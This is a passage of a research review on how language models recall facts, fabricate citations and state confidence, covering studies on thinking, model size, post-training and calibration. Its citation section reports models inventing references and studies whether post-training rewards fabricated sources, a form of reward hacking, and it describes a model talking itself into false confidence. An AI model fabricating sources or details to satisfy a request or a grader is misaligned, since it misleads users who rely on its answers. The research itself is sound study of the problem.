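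Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that generating more text, whatever its content, gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it matched the original length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole gain.

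On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined. Over many attempts at each question, filler never fully matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the one that stated the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, real facts helped considerably more than filler.

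The same process can go wrong, because the model may hallucinate the intermediate facts it uses. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 26% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question and found a smaller gap. When they kept only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

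Training can improve this kind of recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60% to 70% on new questions from the same trivia set, and from 31% to 35% on questions that people had typed into Google. The model's reasoning grew only slightly longer, and often it reached the right answer sooner after training. Wrong answers and declining to answer both earned zero reward, so part of the gain may come from the model guessing more often.

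### More correct answers or more guesses?

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Most of the 14 models tested did not become consistently more accurate when made to reason for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. GPT-OSS-20B's share rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when reasoning briefly.

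In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a researcher had received an honour. It declined to answer after little thinking, but with more thinking it made up supporting details and went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

But these comparisons are all between shorter and longer thinking, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues also made that comparison, in an appendix, and mostly found that thinking helped. Their SimpleQA results are below, as percentages of all questions. For GPT-5, "without" means its minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens in these tests.

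| Model | Right, without → with thinking | Wrong, without → with thinking | Declined, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |

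GPT-5's improvement can't come from guessing alone, because it attempted about 12 more questions in every hundred but got 21 more right. It must have corrected many of its earlier mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 29 more, with 10 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones, which looks like a mix of better recall and more guessing. Qwen3-8B gained no correct answers, but thinking made it decline more often, which removed more than half of its errors.

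Thinking therefore tends to add correct answers when the model has stored the facts, while its effect on guessing varies by model. The benefit comes early, since the runs with thinking in this table averaged about 190 to 620 tokens, and thinking beyond that mostly changed how often the models attempted an answer.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can do. Let A be the right answer to a question c, M the trained model, and R the answer it gives after any amount of thinking. Then

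I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model itself does. If the model contains none, and there are m equally likely answers, the probability of not giving the right one is at least 1 − log 2 / log m. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, that comes to about 88%. (The bound is loose, since a random guess would miss more than 99% of the time.) None of this stops thinking from helping with an encoded fact, because the information is then already in the parameters.

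The most widely reported evidence that thinking increases errors came from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document describing the models' safety tests, OpenAI (2025) reported these results alongside those of an earlier model, o1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
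| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The middle column shows the share of wrong answers, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the "hallucination rate". If the last column shows declined questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so makes more true and more false ones.

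All three models think before they answer, so these figures don't measure the effect of thinking. Thinking models can still differ greatly in how readily they guess, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes that difference as an improvement in abstention. PersonQA is also hard to assess from outside. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI did not appear to have published further details about it.

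### How near-complete encoding fits with a storage limit

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded at least 95% of WikiProfile, yet the best models get no more than 28% of Li's most obscure questions right. The main reason for the gap is the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models too. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as training text, and an article's opening paragraph usually holds its best-known facts. Li's hardest questions concern such things as minor Russian rivers, and even the least-viewed fifth of WikiProfile is probably well known by comparison.

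The storage limit does appear in WikiProfile, but in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. This resembles the middle tiers of Li's test, where accuracy rises from near zero to near the ceiling within the range of existing model sizes. A set of more obscure facts would presumably show the same rise at larger sizes.

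Some errors on Li's hardest questions may still be failures of recall, since that test can't distinguish them from missing facts. Whether thinking helps is a rough clue to which kind an error is. Thinking doubled GPT-5's correct answers on SimpleQA but added none for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that GPT-5 had stored many facts it couldn't recall without thinking and that Qwen3-8B mostly lacked them. Similarly, Ma and Hewitt's training raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 10 points on trivia but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, a gain that was not statistically significant.

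The evidence is mixed. Gekhman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to 100 attempts at each question in SimpleQA-Verified, and thinking nearly doubled the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, which are more likely with so many attempts. If the rest reflect stored facts, a fairly small model can store many facts that it almost never produces in a single answer.

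## Fabricated citations

A reference to a scientific paper gives its authors, year, title, place of publication and often a DOI, a unique identifier. A model may get some of these facts right and others wrong, so false references range from complete inventions to real papers with the wrong year. Larger models generally produce fewer of both in tests that require a fixed number of references. Post-training and the wording of the request also strongly affect how many false references appear, because they change how often a model gives a reference at all.

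### How a model composes a reference

A model generates a reference from left to right, like any other text. Suppose a user asks for works on democratic elections in a standard academic format. The format requires a surname, then initials, a year in brackets, a title, and a journal or publisher. As with Kalai's birthday, the model will probably fill in every field, even if it hasn't stored the right details.

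Some fields of a citation are easier to guess than others. A paper on malaria nets probably appeared in a medical journal, and its title probably contains the word "malaria", but the model has to have memorized the exact year and DOI. An error in one field can also lead to errors in later ones, because the model predicts each field from those before it. If it writes the wrong surname, it may then produce a title that sounds like that person's work.

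In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) collected 8,913 references from 38 models and described a gradual change from inventing references to recalling them as models grow.

The smallest models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which only 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine references on political science cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in its references on all 24 topics.

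Somewhat better models often name a real work but get some of its fields wrong. The largest get most references entirely right. The Llama family shows the change:

| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column combines real works that have an error in them with references that the checking tool left for a person to judge.

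Most false references in a larger collection also resembled real papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models against three databases. It scored each reference out of 100 for how closely it matched a database entry, with the title worth 60 points and the authors and year worth 20 each. References scoring below 80 counted as false. Of these, 58% scored between 65 and 79 and were probably real papers with some details wrong. Another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

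Models also repeat real references more consistently than false ones. When Naser sent each request three times, 89% of the references that a model gave at least twice matched a database entry, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. This is expected if a model recalls real references but fills in the details of false ones partly by chance.

### Size and topic

Smith and colleagues asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

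A tool called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its fields with the records it found. A matching field scored 1, a contradicted field −1, and a field that the tool couldn't confirm 0, with partial credit for abbreviations and incomplete matches. The title and the identifier each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. Fields that the model left out didn't count, and the total couldn't fall below zero. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no DOI therefore scores

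(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

Another model, Kimi K2, rated the work as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). Multiplying the two scores gives the reference's quality. A low average can therefore come from fabricated works, real works cited with several errors, or real works on the wrong subject.

Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors therefore tested the tool against human judgement, without using Smith's ratings. Its ratings matched the reviewers' in 94% of cases, and it never accepted a reference that they considered invented. In all 17 disagreements, the tool failed to confirm a real work whose reference had at least one wrong detail. If anything, the tool slightly understates how much the models know.

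The main result is a formula fitted to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues define P as the parameter count, but the formula only makes sense with P in billions. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters would score almost exactly 1 on every topic if P were 8,000,000,000 instead of 8.

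For an 8-billion-parameter model and climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 = −1.06, which gives a quality of 0.26. The same calculation for a larger model and a rarer topic gives:

| Topic | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (S = 1.2 million) | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Rural school dropout (S = 32) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

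A model about 50 times larger does only slightly better on the rare topic than the small model does on climate change. Still, matching the quality gain from a tenfold increase in parameters would take more than a thousand times as many works on a topic.

S is only a rough measure of how much text about a topic a model was trained on. A broad topic also gives the model more works to choose from, and because the model picks its own ten references, it can cite only famous ones. The correct references suggest that models learn famous works first. The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

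This fits the storage limits described earlier, but Smith and colleagues propose a different mechanism, interference. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap. In a space of N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N. Larger models have more dimensions and so less interference, while repetition in the training data strengthens a fact's signal. The model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. A weak signal might produce a partly correct reference, which an all-or-nothing store would not. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the S-shaped fit does not establish this mechanism, since other explanations could produce the same curve.

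The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic adds 18%. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between models of the same size. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a typical topic, the formula predicts a quality score of about 0.15, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36, barely better than Llama 3.1 8B.

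Thinking didn't reliably help either. It raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the 14B version's from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32B version's from 0.29 to 0.21.

### The 50-trillion-parameter estimate

Smith and colleagues also use the formula to estimate how large a model would have to be to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their answer is about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. The published coefficients give a lower figure. Since σ(2.20) = 0.90,

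log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52

which is about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding in the coefficients can't explain the difference, because it would shift the answer by only a trillion or two.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the coefficient for size. Moving that coefficient by one standard error, 0.09, gives estimates from 18 to 66 trillion parameters. Smith and colleagues also fitted a version scored only on whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. In that version, reaching 0.90 would take about 4 trillion parameters.

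The true uncertainty is larger still, because the standard errors treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, although each model appears 24 times. The estimate also extends the curve by a factor of about 80 to 120 beyond the largest model used for the fit, which had 405 billion parameters. The formula is already wrong on rural school dropout at 1.6 trillion parameters, where it predicts 0.56 but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.43. On climate change the same model scored 0.90, close to the predicted 0.91.

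The safest conclusion is that language models' references on very obscure topics improve slowly as the models grow. Nobody would need to build a 50-trillion-parameter model to fix this particular topic, since repeating the 32 known works more often in the training data would presumably take far fewer resources.

### Larger and smaller models of one generation

Naser's audit includes two pairs of models from the same developer and generation, and the larger model did better in both. The table gives the share of references counted as false at the usual cut-off of 80 and at a looser one of 65, which accepts most real papers cited with minor errors.

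| Smaller → larger model | False, cut-off 80 | False, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 49.4% → 33.5% | 18.0% → 11.8% |
| GPT-5 nano → mini | 23.3% → 11.4% | 17.8% → 9.3% |

The choice of cut-off greatly changes the rates but hardly affects the relative improvement. With either cut-off, the larger Llama model had about a third fewer false references than the smaller one, and the larger GPT-5 model had about half as many as the smaller one. Smith and colleagues tested the same four models and also found that the larger model in each pair did better.

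The Llama comparison is more informative because Meta published the sizes of its models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose those of its GPT-5 models. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. The improvement came without an increase in the parameters used for each token, which supports the view that knowledge depends mainly on the total number of parameters. However, the models in each pair may also differ in training.

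Newer models were not always better. With the cut-off of 80, the share of false references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Like other comparisons between successive commercial releases, these are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

### Post-training and requests for sources

Post-training makes models offer far more citations, which gives them more chances to fabricate one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training also teaches models to fabricate. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy for what people want while doing worse on what they actually want. An answer with sources looks better than one without, and a grader who doesn't check the sources will reward real and invented ones equally. This is a special case of the incentive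 to guess.

Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works with fewer than 50 citations, and a third had no correct citation. The versions came from Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, each tested as a base model and after each of three successive stages of post-training. Every version answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Naboulsi then checked the citations using databases and a model with web search, and counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

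On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the final stage. When Naboulsi added three more models, the share rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Before collecting any answers, Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, where he expected reward hacking to create the strongest incentive to invent a source. Post-training instead raised fabrication broadly. With 12 models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

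A simple reward explanation also fits the timing poorly. Much of the rise came in the first stage, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no grader rewards it. OLMo 2's fabrication rate across all questions rose from 3% to 34% in that stage. It reached 49% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then stayed there. This second increase could reflect a preference for answers with more sources.

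Naboulsi's own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that base models have few chances to fabricate citations because they rarely cite anything. The fabrication rate among answers that cite something is roughly the share of all answers with a fabricated citation divided by the share with any citation.

| Model | Stage | Any citation | Fabricated citation | Fabricated, as a share of citing answers |
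|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |

For two of the three families, post-training barely changed the share of citations that were fabricated. It made the models cite four to fourteen times as often, and fabricated citations increased in proportion. Only the smallest model became clearly more likely to fabricate when it cited. The comparison is rough, since base models may cite on different questions than post-trained models do, but it suggests that most of the increase in fabricated citations came from citing more often.

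The two Tülu models share a post-training recipe, so they can also be compared by size. The final 70-billion-parameter model fabricated citations in 41% of its answers, compared with 53% for the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model cited slightly more often. The ninefold increase in size reduced this rate by less than a quarter.

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from asking the same questions with and without a request for at least two academic citations. Adding the request raised the share of answers with fabricated citations from about 34% to about 74% for the nine post-trained models. For the three base models, the share fell from 9% to less than 1%, because they mostly stopped giving citations.

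Longer answers have more room for citations, so another prompt asked for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs but did not mention sources. With this prompt, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers. Asking for sources therefore had a much larger effect than asking for length.

The contrast between base and post-trained models is less clear than it first appeared. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three models added later, was released as a base model, but its rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, much as the rates of post-trained models did. Naboulsi could not explain why. The increase in post-trained models was almost unchanged in the larger set of models.

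Instruction-following alone could explain all of this. If the user asks for two sources and a post-trained model can recall only one, it may comply by inventing the second, even if no grader ever rewarded a false citation. Naboulsi acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from reward hacking. Doing so would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

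A further test did show that a poorly designed reward could cause the problem. Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether the cited sources existed. The grader scored the post-trained answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. Such a grader would reward a model for adding citations, even fabricated ones.

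The prompt can also reduce fabrication. A fourth version included an instruction to say so if the model wasn't certain that a source existed. Compared with the bare question, this version reduced fabrication across all 12 models from 29% to 8% on obscure works and from 55% to 14% on questions with no correct citation. These models could evidently avoid many fabrications without knowing more.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand and found that about one in five of those the process had labelled fabricated were real, and that it had missed about one in five of the actual fabrications. Naboulsi was the only person labelling the citations. A later correction raised the measured rates. Asking for sources raised fabrication in post-trained models from 32% to 57% without the correction and from 34% to 74% with it.

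The model's internal activations seem to contain some information about which of its citations are false. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model as it processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from questions not used in training, the classifier ranked the fabricated one as more suspect 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. A citation-trained classifier could help developers detect fabrications, but this result doesn't show that the model knows a citation is false in any ordinary sense.

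### Newer models that cite more

In Naser's audit, no model gave a formal reference unless the prompt asked for one, but models behaved differently on research-level mathematics. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models without internet access 90 problems each, most of them unsolved. An AI agent with web search then checked every paper, book or website that the models mentioned in their reasoning. It judged at least one reference to be fake in 54% of the 720 reasoning texts.

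The eight models form four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from one developer:

| Older → newer model | References per reasoning text | Fake references per reasoning text | Share that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5% → 14% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 22% → 21% |
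| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22% → 15% |

In every pair, the larger model invented more references than the smaller one, but the share of references that were fake rose in only two pairs. A smaller share of the larger Qwen model's references were fake, but it invented slightly more because it cited more overall. These counts cover the models' reasoning, so they don't show how many fake references appeared in the final answers.

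Model size probably doesn't explain the increase in citations. In the smaller Qwen pair, the newer model has only 35 billion parameters to the older one's 30 billion, but it gives more than five times as many references. Son and colleagues suspect that training with search tools is the cause. Developers increasingly reward models for supporting their claims with documents they find online. A model trained this way may keep citing when search is off and make up the references it would otherwise have looked up. This is a conjecture, since the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. If it is right, turning search back on should help, though Naboulsi notes that even commercial legal research tools with retrieval still make factual errors.

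DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, had the highest score of all 38 models in Smith and colleagues' test, but here it invented more references per problem than any other model. A model asked for ten references on climate change can choose works it recalls well, but while working on an obscure mathematical problem it may need a source for one particular claim and be unable to recall any. A model's score on the first task is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fabricate references on the second.

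As in Naboulsi's experiment, a different prompt helped. Son and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 500 problems, with and without instructions to attempt the problem itself and state which steps remained unresolved. The instructions reduced the share of responses with fabricated citations from 38% to 7%.

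## Confidence and correctness as models grow

A false date or an invented reference does less harm if the model also signals that it is unsure. Larger models often look better at this because their stated confidence is closer to their accuracy. Much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone, since the larger model is about as confident as the smaller one but is right more often.

### Reading a model's confidence

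Researchers read confidence in three main ways.

- Token probabilities. If a model picks option B in a multiple-choice test with a probability of 0.8, its confidence is 80%. For longer answers, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "yes".
- Agreement among repeated answers. Someone asks for the capital of France ten times. If eight of the replies amount to "Paris", however they are worded, the confidence is 80%.
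- Stated percentages. The prompt asks the model to give a number along with its answer. This is the easiest method to use with commercial chatbots, many of which don't reveal their token probabilities.

The three methods can disagree about the same answer. A model could state 90% confidence every time it is asked for a person's birthday but give a different date each time, which indicates very low confidence by the second method.

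### Three measures

Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts answers into ranges by confidence, such as 80–90%, and takes the gap in each range between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in range b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

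The Brier score averages (confidence − result)² over individual answers, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The third measure, AUROC, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5.

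In an invented example with three models, A and B assign 90% confidence to every answer. C assigns 70% to half of its answers and 10% to the other half, and is right on 70% of the first half and 10% of the second.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Calibration error | 50 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Ranking score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

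Model B has a fifth of Model A's calibration error and a much better Brier score, but neither model's confidence would help a user choose which answers to check. Of the three measures, only the ranking score shows this. Model C is wrong as often as Model A, but a user who checks only its low-confidence answers will find three-quarters of its errors.

Giving every answer the same confidence can even produce a perfect calibration score. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of answers, half of them right, and gave each one a confidence of 50%. The calibration error was zero and the ranking score was 0.50.

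### Stated confidence that barely changes with size

Real models can come close to this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, one on school science and the other, TruthfulQA, made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests.

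The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family and size | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 14 billion | Science | 34% → 92% | 50 → 2 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| | TruthfulQA | 22% → 79% | 63 → 13 | 0.48 → 0.63 |
| Gemma 3, 1 → 12 billion | Science | 26% → 89% | 69 → 7 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| | TruthfulQA | 24% → 67% | 68 → 26 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
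| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 → 8 billion | Science | 26% → 76% | 55 → 16 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| | TruthfulQA | 25% → 51% | 54 → 40 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

Calibration error fell in every row because accuracy rose towards confidence, which barely changed. The clearest case is Gemma 3 on the science questions, where calibration error fell by 62 points but the larger model's confidence still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance.

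Unlike Model B, some of the larger models had become better at identifying their wrong answers. The ranking score rose by more than 0.1 in three of the six rows, although even the best score, 0.66, is modest.

Calibration error is also fairly easy to reduce after training. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to learn how to convert each model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. For the smallest Gemma model on the science questions, this cut the calibration error from 69 points to 3. The ranking score stayed the same, because the correction lowers the confidence values without changing their order. Users would learn that the model is usually wrong, but they would be no better able to tell which answers are right. Different kinds of question also need different corrections.

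### Better calibration on SimpleQA

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about size. On SimpleQA, calibration error was about 80 points for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and 45 for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

A little arithmetic suggests that most of this is the same effect. When a model is overconfident in every range, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the accuracy back therefore recovers the average confidence. For all six models that Chhikara tested, the sum is between 80% and 86%. Between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, calibration error fell by 35 points and accuracy rose by 30, which leaves only about 5 points for lower confidence. (This is approximate, since the models declined some of the questions.)

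Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the model. When Chhikara gave GPT-4o four possible answers to each question, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its calibration error fell from 45 points to 4. The model had the same stored facts, but the easier format brought its accuracy close to its usual confidence.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

A model whose confidence varies less than its accuracy will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in 11 models, using an analysis registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

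One of the six tests, LifeEval, controls difficulty directly. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the real figure was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, but the real figure was 92%.

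The study includes two sizes of Llama 3.1, which makes it possible to follow accuracy and confidence separately as a model grows.

| Test | Accuracy, 8 → 70 billion | Average confidence, 8 → 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 69% → 79% | 86% → 91% |
| Science questions | 91% → 95% | 95% → 95% |
| Reading comprehension | 84% → 92% | 86% → 86% |
| Logic puzzles | 34% → 38% | 89% → 90% |
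| LifeEval | 48% → 54% | 60% → 72% |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% → 52% | 71% → 64% |

Confidence hardly changed with model size on the science, reading and logic tests. The larger model was slightly underconfident on the reading test and still overconfident by 51 points on the logic puzzles. On LifeEval, the larger model was more overconfident than the smaller one because confidence rose more than accuracy.

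The last row isolates confidence best because Michael and colleagues supplied the answers, so the larger model could not gain from answering better. Of those answers, 52% were right. The larger model's average confidence was 7 points lower than the smaller model's and closer to the true 52%. Its calibration error was also lower, at 14 points compared with 20. The larger model was therefore better at judging answers, although this result comes from one pair of models.

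Higher accuracy can eventually make calibration worse. OpenAI's o3 stated an average confidence of 76–83% on the trivia, science, reading and logic tests but got 86–98% of the answers right. If its accuracy rose further and its confidence did not, its calibration error would grow.

Models trained to think did much better on LifeEval. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Memorization explains some of this difference. An automated check found clear signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had recalled values from the life tables in about 71% of their answers. It found almost no such signs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, but their calibration errors of 4 and 6 points were still well below the 15-point average of the models without this training.

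### Separating confidence from accuracy

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy by comparing three models, with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters, only on difficult science and mathematics questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. This left 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones for each model. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size, and they concluded that larger models tend to be less well calibrated when accuracy is equal.

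The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The three models come from different developers and cover a narrow range of sizes. The confidence estimates also came from a probe rather than from the model itself. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. Hager and colleagues trained the probes on easy questions that the models nearly always answered correctly, so the training data contained few errors. When they trained probes on deliberately weakened copies of the models, which made more errors, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The upward trend may therefore have more to do with how they trained the first probes than with the models.

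Ranking scores also set accuracy aside, since a model can't improve them just by being right more often. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) compared five models, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They scored confidence in nine ways, mostly by asking the model to judge its own answers and reading the token probabilities of its verdict. Accuracy rose with model size, but the ranking score showed no trend.

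These are the results for the smallest model, Ministral 3, and for GPT-4.1, using the best-scoring method for each model and test:

| Test | Accuracy, Ministral / GPT-4.1 | Ranking score, Ministral / GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40% / 74% | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 36% / 64% | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| MedMCQA, medical entrance exams | 22% / 45% | 0.74 / 0.67 |

Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates both models' scores. The simplest method is to ask once whether a single answer is correct. With that method, the small model's lead shrinks to 0.05 on MMLU and 0.01 on MedMCQA, while GPT-4.1 leads by 0.14 on TruthfulQA. The models also come from different families, so differences in training may hide an effect of size.

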